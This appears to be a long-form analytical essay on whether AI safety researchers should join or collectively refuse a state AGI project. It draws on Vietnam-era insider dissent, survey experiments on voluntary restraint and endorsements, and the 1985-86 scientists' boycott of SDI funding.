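If a cautious researcher refuses a post, it may stay empty if the project's reputation is bad enough, though companies have sometimes taken on military AI work that a rival refused. A government can also raise salaries, offer computing power or appeal to patriotism. It is hard to know in advance whether these would attract people as able as those who refused.

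Even an excellent researcher changes little if nobody has to listen to her. One of MacAskill's examples is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them less efficient than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He could do this because he controlled the factories. If a safety researcher's post is purely advisory and the director ignores safety advice, replacing her with someone less cautious won't change which model the project runs or when.

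Automation could make staff of every kind less important. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026, proposes a joint work stoppage at AI companies. A reader commented that progress might depend more on the amount of computing power and other resources than on researchers. The proposer replied that the companies still need their researchers, but agreed that the time in which researchers could have a major effect may be running out. If AI systems do most of the project's research, an engineer who refuses will barely delay it. A person with authority to stop a run would then matter more, because fewer people inside could object, resign or give evidence.

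### A break-even example

A simple example with invented figures shows how much influence the researcher needs. It leaves out the benefits of AGI and the risk from rival projects. Suppose the state project will go ahead whatever she does, with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If the outside opposition wins binding limits on the project, the risk falls to 10 percent. By joining, she cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points more than her substitute would, whether or not the opposition wins.

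Let *q* be the opposition's chance of winning. The risk if she refuses, in percentage points, is 20 − 10*q*. If her joining lowers *q* by Δ*q*, it adds 10Δ*q* to the risk, while her work subtracts 0.1. She therefore does net harm only if

10Δ*q* > 0.1, or Δ*q* > 0.01.

A researcher's joining is harmful only if it lowers the opposition's chance of winning by more than one percentage point. For example, if she refuses, the opposition's chance is 30 percent and the risk is 17 percent. If she joins and the chance falls to 29 percent, the risk rises to 17.1 percent before counting her work, which brings it back to 17 percent.

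The threshold is the same whether the opposition's chance is 30 or 60 percent. But if that chance is only half a percent, she can't reduce it by a full point, so joining can't do net harm. The threshold also depends on the other assumptions. If her post is mostly advisory and she cuts the risk by only 0.01 points, the threshold falls to 0.1 points. If the limits would reduce the risk only to 18 percent, it rises to five points.

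Most researchers are probably not important enough to the opposition for their loss to lower its chance of success by a full percentage point. A few might be, such as a scientist who is already legislators' main witness. But a 0.1-point reduction in the danger may also be an overestimate, because it implies that one employee removes a two-hundredth of the whole danger.

Suppose fifty researchers receive offers and the opposition starts with a 40 percent chance of winning. The table shows how the result depends on the way the researchers' effects combine. All figures are in percentage points.

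| Who joins | Risk removed by their work | Fall in the opposition's chance | Risk added by that fall | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Fifty, if their effects simply add up | 5 | 10 | 1 | −4 |
| Fifty, if their work overlaps and they were the opposition's main experts | 2 | 25 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

If the effects simply add up, fifty people should decide as one person would, but in the last row the effects don't simply add up. The fiftieth safety researcher finds fewer new problems than the first because their work overlaps, and the opposition loses more than fifty times what it would lose from one departure because nobody with the same expertise is left to speak for it. Each researcher can be right that joining alone would reduce the risk, even though it increases if they all join. Those who decide later could notice that others have joined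 and stay out, but if the offers are confidential and arrive in the same month, each may assume that the other forty-nine are still outside.

Insiders can also gain leverage if many of them join. Fifty safety researchers could threaten to resign together and might win a veto that none could get alone. If the veto let them cut the risk by more than 2.5 points, joining would be better despite the heavy loss to the opposition.

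A joint refusal differs from a single one because the government may run out of good substitutes. If one researcher refuses, it hires the next person on its list, but if fifty refuse, it may have to appoint people with little relevant training. Legislators and journalists are also much more likely to notice, so the refusal puts more pressure on the government to accept limits. But if the government goes ahead anyway, the project will have worse safety staff than after a single refusal.

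### Why influence from inside may fail

The researcher's 0.1 points depend on her speaking up and on somebody acting on what she says. Thomson described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War failed to achieve either.

He called one cause the effectiveness trap. An official's standing depends on a reputation for effectiveness, which he may lose by objecting too often. So he keeps quiet about today's decision to save his influence for a more important one later. He also doesn't resign, because he would lose even the small chance of preventing something bad. The trap could be worse in an AGI project, where each model is likely to be more powerful than the last. A researcher who lets one risky run pass to save her influence for a more dangerous one can find the same reason to keep quiet when that run comes, because she can expect another, still more dangerous, to follow.

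Officials who did speak up faced what Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, a senior State Department official, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to be the in-house devil's advocate. They occasionally asked him for the case against escalation, listened politely, and then went ahead with escalation. Thomson supposed that this let Ball feel he had fought for what was right and let the others feel they had given the opposing view a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Calvert's model implies that a leader learns almost nothing from an objection he expected.

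Thomson also describes something close to the legitimation that opponents of joining fear. Officials who doubted the war often had the job of calming its critics, because their superiors thought them best able to reassure other doubters. One of his White House colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his time on public relations, drafting replies to prominent critics and meeting Quakers and clergymen. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and lost a fight to add a question mark to its title.

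Insiders may also come to support what they joined to restrain. Thomson observed that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, and that each further decision makes it harder to admit a mistake. Their compromises can also backfire. In late 1964 and early 1965, some State Department planners who opposed bombing North Vietnam suggested sending ground troops instead, to gain leverage for peace talks. Others urged bombing to avoid a land war. By the end of 1965 the United States was bombing the North and fighting a growing ground war, with no prospect of talks. A safety researcher who offers to approve a larger model in return for a delay in its military use might similarly get the larger model without the delay.

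MacAskill considers the risk that an idealist's colleagues will corrupt her, and suggests that she publicly declare her intentions or even sign a legal deed to donate her income. These remedies suit a donor better than an insider, because others can check whether money has reached a charity but can't easily check whether a researcher argued hard enough in a classified meeting.

Hirschman was struck by how reluctant American officials were to resign in protest. He explained this by the difference between private and public goods. A customer can get rid of a bad car by no longer buying it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it, and may fear that the war will go worse without him. His reason to stay and prevent the worst therefore gets stronger as the policy deteriorates and he expects the government to do more harm. An AGI project is an extreme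 case, because resigning does not protect a researcher from a catastrophe that would affect everyone. If she relies on the replacement argument alone, she may never find a point at which she should leave.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later article on Hirschman's ideas, complicates this picture by arguing that limited opportunities to leave can encourage people to organise and speak up. It argues that leaders should respond both when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but may not when leaving is possible but difficult. A researcher in a classified project, who could resign but perhaps not explain why, would probably be in that middle position.

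Thomson was one disappointed participant, and he couldn't show what would have happened if the doubters had left. He conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or resigned earlier. He also wrote that as the experts became more pessimistic, loyal and energetic "can-do guys" took their places, which is close to what the replacement argument predicts.

Some insiders do change decisions. In March 1968, the new defence secretary, Clark Clifford, reviewed the generals' request for about 200,000 more troops and turned against further escalation. He helped persuade Johnson to send far fewer and to restrict the bombing of the North, though the Tet Offensive had also increased opposition to the war outside the government. But Clifford ran the Pentagon, and Johnson had regarded him as a supporter of the war, so his doubts were more surprising than Ball's. A known sceptic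 in an advisory post would lack Clifford's authority, and their doubts would not come as a surprise.

Procedures can help people who lack Clifford's rank. In 2007, American intelligence agencies reversed their earlier judgement and concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme. According to a New York Times report quoted in a comment on *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, officials had stopped pushing analysts towards unanimity and had set up "red teams" to look for weaknesses in the conclusions. Ball also had a formal role as a critic, but his colleagues could listen to his objections and then carry on as before. Before accepting a post, a safety researcher should therefore ask whether anyone must answer her objections in writing, and whether the project can go ahead before they do.

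### Refusing together

Someone who accepts the replacement argument can still prefer a joint refusal to joining. But if she refuses and nobody follows, a less careful person might take the post. A conditional pledge removes much of this risk, because each signer commits to refuse only once enough others have signed. If too few sign, she remains free to join and try to limit the harm.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies this idea to people who already work for AI companies. Each signer would promise to stop work on advancing AI for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every leading company signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The proposer suggests counting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the leading companies, and leaves *K* and *N* open. One motive for the plan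 is the worry that researchers legitimise the technology by continuing to work on it, because the public may underestimate the danger when the people who know it best don't stop.

The plan starts with a survey to find out what version of the pledge researchers would accept. A website would then verify each signer's name and employer, keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, and publish running totals without identifying the companies. Even an incomplete total would show outsiders how many people were willing to make a personal sacrifice. The mid-1980s pledge to refuse missile-defence money, by contrast, bound its signers from the start.

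Requiring signatures from every company addresses the risk of one company replacing another, as well as one researcher replacing another, because a cautious company's staff would not stop while a reckless company's staff carried on. It also makes the pledge hard to trigger. One reader estimated that the less trustworthy companies were two to five months behind the leader, so a year's pause would need xAI's staff to take part. Chinese researchers might face consequences well beyond losing a job. In the United States, foreign researchers on some work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if dismissed. The proposer also had no risk-free way to verify signers without alerting their employers, and was not in a position to organise the pledge.

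Organisers of a pledge against joining a state project would need to count likely recruits rather than current employees, so they would have to guess whom the government wanted. The number of signatures needed for the pledge to take effect should be high enough that the government could not easily fill the posts with equally able people, but low enough to be reached. Officials who vet applicants for security clearances might ask them whether they had signed. Collecting signatures would be safest before recruitment began, while researchers could still discuss the project openly.

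Researchers would be most tempted to break the pledge once it took effect. If forty-nine of the fifty refused to join, the last would be competing with much weaker candidates, so she could do more good inside the project than if the others were also available. The government would have strong reason to offer her more authority, and her reputation would be more useful to it. Publishing the signatures would make accepting embarrassing, but she could sincerely reply that somebody careful had to be there.

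## Experiments on endorsements and voluntary restraint

The argument against joining depends on how people react to reassurance, which social scientists can test with survey experiments. They randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a short description, called a vignette, and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be sampling error must come from the text. No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when a named safety researcher joins an AI developer, whether a company or a government. The closest evidence comes from work on environmental rules, war, arms control and police reform.

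### Voluntary restraint and the demand for rules

People may see less need to restrain an organisation that seems to be restraining itself. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this idea on companies. They asked voters, activists and government officials whether they supported strict environmental regulations, and whether they would still support them if companies voluntarily made some of the required changes.

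One of the six issues was fuel efficiency. Respondents first said whether the US government should require every new car to do at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. They then imagined that all car companies had promised a lower minimum, 50 for some respondents and 40 for others, and answered again. In another scenario, only half the companies had made the promise. According to the *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), the weaker promises were modest because federal rules already called for a combined average of 38 to 39 miles per gallon from cars and light trucks by 2020. On another issue, respondents considered whether the government should still ban insecticides that may kill bees if the makers offered only to train farmers to apply them safely.

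The table gives results for two groups of activists: 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation charity, and 1,722 people who had signed a petition on climate change. Each person considered three issues, and the ranges show how the average effect varied between the first, second and third. Support for regulation is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Voluntary promise | Change in support, Audubon group | Change in support, petition signers |
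|---|---|---|
| All companies, stronger promise | −20 to −21 | −17 to −19 |
| All companies, weaker promise | −13 to −16 | −10 to −13 |
| Half the companies, stronger promise | −2 to −3 | −1 |
| Half the companies, weaker promise | −1 to −3 | 0 to +1 |

Judging by the sample sizes, each figure has a sampling error of roughly two or three points either way. The effects of industry-wide promises are therefore much too large to be due to chance, but a promise by half the industry may have no effect. A sample of 1,708 American adults and two samples of officials also became less keen on regulation, again mostly when the whole industry took part.

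These results support the claim that visible restraint weakens outside opposition. Even people who had given money to an environmental charity or signed a petition wanted less regulation after reading a few sentences. But the results don't show that the promises misled anyone. The vignettes asked respondents to suppose that companies would do what they had promised, and if every new car will do 50 miles per gallon, a rule requiring 60 achieves less. A famous researcher's appointment to a state AGI project comes with no such definite commitment, so people might react to it less, or just as strongly but with less justification.

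The design may also have exaggerated the effects. Respondents answered the same question up to three times, so they could see what the researchers had changed and may have felt that the change called for a different answer. The order of the scenarios mattered too. In the Audubon group, people who read first about the half-industry promise lowered their support by 6 points in response to its stronger version, while people who had already read about the industry-wide promise did not lower theirs. Respondents seem to have judged each promise partly against the one before it. A safety appointment might similarly reassure people more if they compare the project with one that has no safety staff than with one under independent audit.

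It is unclear which row of the table a state AGI project would resemble. If the government absorbed all American AGI work, the project's safeguards would cover the whole industry. If the government ran a laboratory alongside the existing companies, the safeguards would cover only part of the industry, and the activists gave almost no credit for partial coverage. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to the industry-wide scenario, since several leading companies signed it. On this evidence, the accord could reduce support for binding rules even if its promises go little further than what the companies already do.

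Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. A Swiss study, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), reaches a similar conclusion about companies' conduct in other countries. But Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found in two studies that announcements of voluntary changes can increase support for legislation, and that the effects depend on people's politics. They had considered both that an announcement might persuade people that companies were handling the problem and that it might alert people to a problem that needed a law.

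The two American teams asked about different kinds of law, which may explain the conflict. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring everyone to adopt the practice that companies had announced, such as selling only cage-free eggs. Malhotra and his colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the companies' promises. People may be happy to make cage-free eggs compulsory once they see that the practice is workable, but they may no longer want to insist on 60 miles per gallon after hearing that cars will do 50. If this explanation is right, a respected safety researcher who persuaded a state project to accept outside audits could make it easier for campaigners to pass a law requiring audits, but harder for them to stop the project.

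### Support from an unexpected quarter

The signalling models imply that a known sceptic's approval should persuade people more than an enthusiast's. Howell and Kriner (2007) looked for a similar pattern in American opinion on war. They compared more than 5,000 congressional speeches about Iraq with trends in public support, and ran three experiments within a national survey. Politicians' appeals were most persuasive when the audience trusted the speaker as like-minded, or when the appeal plainly conflicted with the speaker's own interests. Politicians may adjust what they say to public opinion, so the speeches alone could not establish this, but the experiments avoid that problem.

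This finding applies only partly to a safety researcher who joins a state AGI project. Members of the public who worry about AI may regard her as like-minded, which should make her influential with them. But a prestigious job with a large computing budget is usually in her interest, even if it conflicts with her known opinions. She gives up more by refusing the job or resigning later, so Howell and Kriner's results suggest that a public refusal could be quite persuasive. Joining would be more persuasive if she left a company that paid her several times as much.

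Governments also influence which opinions the public hears. Saunders (2018), in *Leaders, Advisers, and the Political Origins of Elite Support for War*, used a survey experiment and a case study to examine presidential advisers as sources of cues, the brief signals from well-known people that voters use in place of detailed knowledge. She argues that leaders can shape which cues reach the public by accommodating their advisers. A survey experiment can measure how respondents react to an adviser's objection. In practice, a leader who expects a bad reaction has a reason to prevent a public objection by giving the adviser some of what she wants. A safety researcher might win real concessions this way, but the public would see an apparently contented expert and not know about the bargain.

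In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz studied such bargains over arms control, using a mathematical model and historical cases rather than an experiment. In their model, the president and a specialist senator know whether a rival country will keep a treaty, but the senator whose vote decides the outcome does not. A dovish president may want to cut weapons even if the rival will cheat, so his assurances are weak evidence that it will comply. He can overcome this by winning a hawk's endorsement in exchange for a concession, such as more defence spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. If the endorser is hawkish enough, the endorsement stays credible even when other senators know about the exchange.

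An endorsement won with a concession can still be informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the treaty is worth 6 to the president whether or not the rival will cheat. A hawk would need a concession worth at least 2 to support a safe treaty and at least 10 to support an unsafe one. The president will concede 2 but not 10, so other senators who see the hawk's support can infer that the treaty is safe. A moderate might support a safe treaty without any concession and an unsafe one for a concession worth 4. The president would make that concession, so other senators can't infer from the moderate's support whether the treaty is safe.

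By the same logic, a generous salary or budget need not discredit a safety researcher's decision to join if the government could not afford what she would charge to join an unsafe project. But this assumes that she would charge more to join an unsafe project. Unlike the hawkish senator, she may be joining to limit harm, in which case she may charge less for an unsafe project because she thinks she is needed more there.

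Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of treaties. Presidents Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, had no trouble getting the Senate to ratify theirs. President Carter came close to a deal on the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty by offering more defence spending, before a series of crises made the Soviet Union look more dangerous. President Obama won ratification of the New START treaty in 2010 by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of an endorsement, because the rivals, the terms and the partisan motives of opponents also differed, but it suggests that winning a sceptic's support can require large concessions. If a safety researcher joined on condition that the project had a larger testing budget or a guaranteed outside audit, anyone weighing her decision should count that concession as a benefit, even if it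 also made the project easier to win support for.

### From a vignette to a hire

Respondents in an experiment read what the researchers give them, but most people will never hear that a safety researcher has changed jobs. In December 2010, shortly before the Senate voted on New START, a Pew poll cited by Kreps and colleagues found that 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. If an appointment raised trust in a state AGI project by 6 points among people who noticed it, and one person in twenty noticed, average trust would rise by only 0.3 points, although those who noticed might be unusually influential.

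Participants in a vignette experiment usually read one piece of news and answer questions immediately. In a real project, critics would dispute the meaning of the appointment and people might forget it within weeks, so the long-term effect of a single announcement would be smaller than the effect measured in an experiment. However, officials can repeat a famous name for years, which a single vignette does not reproduce either.

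A hire is also harder to interpret than the messages in these studies. The car companies in the vignettes promised a specific change, and a politician who speaks in favour of a war states an opinion. A safety researcher who takes a job may do neither, so people have to guess whether she approves of the project. Any rise in trust may also partly reflect the improvement they expect from her work.

Legislators may react differently from the public, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism* (Poliquin and Hou, 2023) reports an experiment on 514 elected local politicians, in which chief executives' support for specific police reforms had no effect on the politicians. The officials in Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's study did respond to voluntary programmes. One plausible reason for the difference is that a voluntary programme changes the problem a law is supposed to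 solve, while an executive's opinion about policing does not and is not backed by special expertise. A famous safety researcher would have much more relevant expertise than a chief executive talking about the police, so the local politicians' indifference is weak evidence of how a senator would respond to her.

Neither study included many people who could decide what happens to a state AGI project. Malhotra and his colleagues emailed 10,200 officials in 2015, and 923 completed the survey. Only about 100 of them (11 percent) worked at the federal level, including legislative assistants and other staff. The effects did not vary much between local, state and federal officials, which is mildly reassuring. But the officials were considering tuna and plastic packaging, and a classified programme in a race with China would involve stronger loyalties and more pressure from party leaders.

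Survey experiments also can't directly measure how a change in public opinion affects the opposition's chance of winning. In the earlier break-even example, joining did net harm only if it lowered that chance by more than one percentage point. A 3-point fall in public support for limits might make no difference if Congress has already made up its mind, but it could be decisive if a few undecided legislators are watching the polls.

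### The missing experiment

A direct test would give every respondent a news report about a state AGI project with the same budget, secrecy rules and safeguards, and vary only the last paragraph, about the head of safety.

| Final paragraph | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| No mention of a head of safety | The starting level of trust |
| A competent but little-known specialist takes the post | The effect of filling the post |
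| A famous AI enthusiast takes it | The effect of fame without scepticism |
| A famous critic of AGI development takes it | The effect of against-type endorsement |
| The same critic takes it, and says that the project is unsafe and she wants to limit the harm | Whether a frank explanation removes the false trust |
| The same critic publicly refuses it | The effect of a visible refusal |

The most important comparison is between the version with the famous critic and the version with the little-known specialist. Most state projects could fill the post with somebody else, so the critic herself legitimises the project only to the extent that she adds more trust than her substitute would. If both versions produce the same trust, people are reacting to the existence of a safety post, and she does no more damage by accepting it than the specialist would.

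The experimenters should invent the critic and give respondents a short biography. Using a real name would spread a false story about a living person, and most respondents wouldn't recognise it anyway. The biography would tell everyone what only a small minority knows about real safety researchers, so the result would show the effect on a well-informed audience. The experimenters could estimate the size of that audience by separately asking people which real safety researchers they have heard of.

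Respondents would then estimate the probability that the project is adequately safe, and say whether they support funding it. They should answer separate questions about a law requiring independent audits and a law stopping the project, because the conflicting environmental studies suggest that support for the two laws could move in opposite directions. Since respondents give up nothing by stating an opinion, the researchers could also let them donate part of their payment to a group campaigning against the project. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether any effect lasts. If the critic's appointment raised the estimates of safety but changed nothing else, it would work as a signal of safety, but the claim about support would be wrong, at least for the public.

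The public experiment would need about 1,570 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference, if answers on a 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of 30. Six versions would take about 9,400 people, which is expensive but feasible. Officials are much harder to recruit. With 923 of them split between the critic and the specialist, the smallest detectable difference is about 5.5 points. With 100 federal officials it is about 17 points, so researchers would probably miss a modest effect on the people who matter most. Long interviews with congressional staff might reveal more than a survey of them.

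A second experiment should test whether people's trust in the project depends on how much power the researcher has. Half the respondents would read that she can stop any training run, and the other half that she can only advise the director. If both groups trusted the project equally, her presence would be reassuring people whether or not she could protect them. Opponents of joining predict this kind of unearned trust, and the environmental studies could not detect it because every promise in them was genuine.

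Neither experiment would measure what the opposition loses when one of its best advocates leaves. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same article against the project, signed by the famous critic for one group and by a little-known scientist for the other. A third group would read no article. If the article persuaded readers just as well under the little-known scientist's name, the opposition could replace the critic as a public advocate almost as easily as the project could replace her as an employee.

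## The scientists' boycott of missile-defence research

In 1985 and 1986, thousands of American scientists publicly refused money for a missile-defence programme, partly because they thought accepting it would make the programme look credible. Their boycott is the closest precedent for what critics of a state AGI project now propose.

In March 1983, President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars, paid for research on lasers, particle beams, interceptors and the computers that would aim them at Soviet missiles. In 1984, the Pentagon office that ran SDI set up a small branch for basic research under the astrophysicist James Ionson. He began recruiting in March 1985 with a briefing for 240 academics from 124 institutions, according to Physics Today's *Ionson and Mense Leave SDIO* (1988).

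### The value of a university's name

Ionson reportedly told university researchers that month that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program". Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* quotes these remarks in its account of a protest by Paul Gray, the president of MIT. Gray called the claims a "manipulative effort to garner implicit institutional endorsement" and announced that SDI research at MIT did not mean the university approved of the programme.

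Ionson denied that this was his purpose. When Becker (1985) asked him about a similar remark in *SDI director says Soviets have shield*, he replied that he had wanted to show Congress some good unconventional ideas, not to gather political support. When Charles (1988) asked in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* whether the programme was partly a way to win support at universities, Ionson answered, "That's garbage, absolute garbage." But he did publicise the response to his recruiting. After about 3,000 inquiries from scientists, his office described the academic reaction as "immediate and overwhelming".

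Some opponents feared that SDI funding would create a lobby for the programme as well as lend it an endorsement. A letter in MIT's student newspaper argued that the Pentagon had already used thousands of missile and aircraft workers to sway votes in Congress, and wanted university researchers to become a similar constituency. Professors who depended on SDI grants would have a reason to defend its budget, even if MIT's name impressed no legislators.

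Universities tried to solve the problem with disclaimers. MIT's provost, Francis Low, explained that the university accepted SDI projects because it let professors choose their own research, and that it took no position on the programme. Cornell required applicants to state that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. But David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, argued in the same issue of Physics Today that "no set of disclaimers can neutralize the implicit scientific endorsement" that each application would convey to Congress. His objection is more damaging than the earlier one, that few people read disclaimers, because an official can tell Congress how many scientists have applied without naming any university.

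### Counting the people who refused

Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, led the campaign at Cornell. The physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar one at the University of Illinois. Signers of the Cornell petition of June 1985 declared that SDI's "political acceptance" depended crucially on individual scientists and engineers, and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". Organisers later merged the campus petitions. In a version that the American Physical Society has reproduced, the signers said that taking part would lend their institution's name to a programme "of dubious scientific validity" and "give legitimacy to this program" at a time when officials were seeking prestigious institutions to increase support in Congress.

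Scientists also refused for other reasons. Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985) made the same promise in *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* because they thought SDI was technically dubious, expensive and likely to accelerate the arms race. They hoped to persuade the public and Congress, but did not mention legitimacy. So we can't infer from the total number of signers how many accepted the argument about legitimation.

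The pledge spread quickly. By October 1985 it had reached more than 40 campuses, and at 12 of them a majority of the physics faculty had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). In 1986, the organisers counted about 3,850 faculty members and senior researchers, and 2,850 graduate students and junior researchers, among the signatories. According to Kogut, 57 percent of faculty at the country's top 20 physics departments had signed.

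A professor who disapproves of a programme usually just doesn't apply for its money, and nobody hears about it. Ionson's office could count the scientists who were interested in SDI money, but only the pledge let outsiders count those who were not. The count was especially informative where the organisers also knew how many people could have signed. At Illinois, for example, 53 of the 73 physicists had signed by the end of September 1985, according to Physics Today (1985). A legislator who had heard that thousands of scientists wanted SDI grants could now learn that most physicists at a leading department didn't want them.

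How much the signers gave up is less clear. *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (The Press, 1985) reported that Elliott Lieb, a Princeton physicist, expected refusal to hurt individual researchers, and that his colleague Peter Meyers pointed out that other research money was getting scarce. Signers also risked official displeasure. Donald Hicks, a defence under secretary, told senators that he was not keen to give the department's money to people who outspokenly rejected its aims. But Ionson argued that the vast majority of signers worked in fields irrelevant to SDI. An astronomer who could never have won an SDI grant gave up nothing by refusing one. Engineers had more to lose, and at Illinois they signed less readily than physicists. The director of Cornell's electrical engineering department estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts.

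A random sample of physicists shows their opinions better than a petition does. In a telephone poll of 549 members of the American Physical Society, 54 percent thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction and 29 percent disagreed. But they favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77 percent to 21, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Most of those polled therefore shared the boycotters' view of the programme but supported research that the boycotters were refusing to do. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, commissioned the poll, but it probably didn't want the result on laboratory research.

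### Pressure on colleagues

Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer, was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but opposed the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that scientists rely on one another to judge research on its academic merit. If they also start to judge whether a colleague's sponsor serves a just cause, they can influence what she studies for reasons unrelated to the quality of her work. He thought that even informal pressure of this kind damaged universities. Ionson also complained of such pressure, and told Becker that some graduate students had written to him after others encouraged them to withdraw their names from proposals.

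A reader replied in The Scientist's *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that research money comes from political decisions. The reader argued that scientists had no obligation to accept "political money" and should be free to tell others why they refused it. The reader agreed with Ruina that organised resistance could harm universities, but thought this mattered far less than an arms race that might destroy them.

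The reply is convincing about a professor's right to refuse and to explain her refusal. It is weaker on Ruina's main point, since it treats the pressure as an acceptable harm. A graduate student whose supervisor has signed may feel unable to apply for an SDI grant, whatever she thinks of the programme. There was also pressure in the other direction. Gordon Kane, a Michigan physicist, told The Michigan Daily (1985) he had the impression that some engineers there wanted to speak against SDI but expected punishment if they did. A conditional pledge with secret signatures would protect junior researchers somewhat better from both kinds of pressure.

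Scientists can also lend their reputations too easily to the opposition. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, refused to sign a separate statement against SDI because he thought it dishonest to use his credentials to judge a research programme he had not studied. By the same standard, it would be dishonest for a safety researcher outside a classified AGI project to use her credentials to condemn it or to reassure people about it.

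### Objecting from inside

Staff at government and industrial laboratories could not easily join the boycott. They seldom controlled where their funding came from, so for some, pledging to refuse SDI money would have meant promising to resign. Instead, a group that included Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) wrote an open letter to Congress. They objected that the administration had given the false impression of "virtually unanimous support" among scientists and engineers. They asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, rather than end it, while assessing the costs and risks.

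The letter had 14 sponsors, including five Nobel laureates. Another sponsor, J. Carson Mark, had directed theoretical work on new nuclear weapons at Los Alamos for more than 25 years, so he was hard to dismiss as hostile to defence research. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun* reported that more than 1,600 people had signed the letter when the sponsors presented it on 19 June 1986, and that many of them worked on SDI research themselves. A year later, William Graham, the White House science adviser, suggested that hearing more from industry would moderate the debate. Fisher replied in *Feedback* that the letter by then had 2,100 signers from 81 industrial and government laboratories.

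These signers kept their jobs and publicly denied that their work implied support. That is encouraging for safety researchers who hope to join a state AGI project without endorsing it. But the large number of laboratory staff who signed made retaliation harder, and they used arguments in their letter that were already public.

In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist who had helped to develop software for Navy aircraft, joined an SDI advisory panel on the computers that would manage a battle in space. The panel paid $1,000 a day. He resigned in protest on 28 June, after its first meeting, and submitted eight short essays with his resignation letter.

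In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could ever trust the software SDI needed. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviets could change on the day of the attack. The software would run on a computer network that might be partly destroyed, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand. Military programmers usually make software reliable by correcting errors in the field, and the Navy flew them to its ships by helicopter to make these corrections. A nuclear attack would be over too quickly for programmers to correct the errors it revealed.

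His resignation received a lot of attention partly because he was an unlikely critic. He did not object to weapons research in general, and insisted that his reasons were technical rather than political. He was also giving up well-paid work. Howell and Kriner found that people are more persuasive when they speak against their own interests, which suggests that he would be more persuasive than a professor who had never wanted SDI money.

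Parnas's criticism forced officials to respond. Commander James Offutt of the SDI office conceded that it was "probably true" that existing methods would not produce reliable programs, but said the research was meant to find new ones (Mohr 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). In December, Parnas debated two SDI advisers before a Senate subcommittee. One of them, Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Labs, argued that the telephone network worked well despite local failures. Parnas replied that the network had been in constant use and had no enemy trying to make it fail (Gordon 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

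Parnas did not convince everyone in his own field. McCarthy (1985), a founder of AI research, wrote that SDI's opponents had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure", and that simulations could be more demanding than a real attack. Parnas had predicted that the SDI office would find experts who disagreed with him. The panel he left, by then known as the Eastport Study Group (1986), reported that suitable software was within reach. Its members might have concluded the same if he had stayed, but they would have had to answer his objections at their meetings.

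Parnas's essays stayed in use longer than the panel's report. Bowyer (2002) was still using them to teach computing ethics 17 years after they appeared, when missile defence was again a political issue. Parnas held a secret clearance, but he could publish the essays because he relied on general knowledge of software.

### Whether the boycott affected SDI

In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut wrote that the scientists' campaign had convinced many members of Congress that SDI was a mistake. But when the organisers announced their totals in May 1986, both supporters and opponents of SDI thought the pledge was unlikely to cripple it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Opponents hoped only that it would slow funding growth. Gronlund acknowledged that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

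The boycott failed to deprive SDI of researchers. Ionson's branch received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only a tenth of them, so nine in ten applicants would have had to withdraw before it ran short. By 1988 it had about 550 contracts, roughly half of them at universities. The boycott may still have lowered the average ability of applicants, since many physicists at the best departments had signed. But even if every university had refused, SDI would have lost little, because the whole branch received only 3 percent of SDI's budget.

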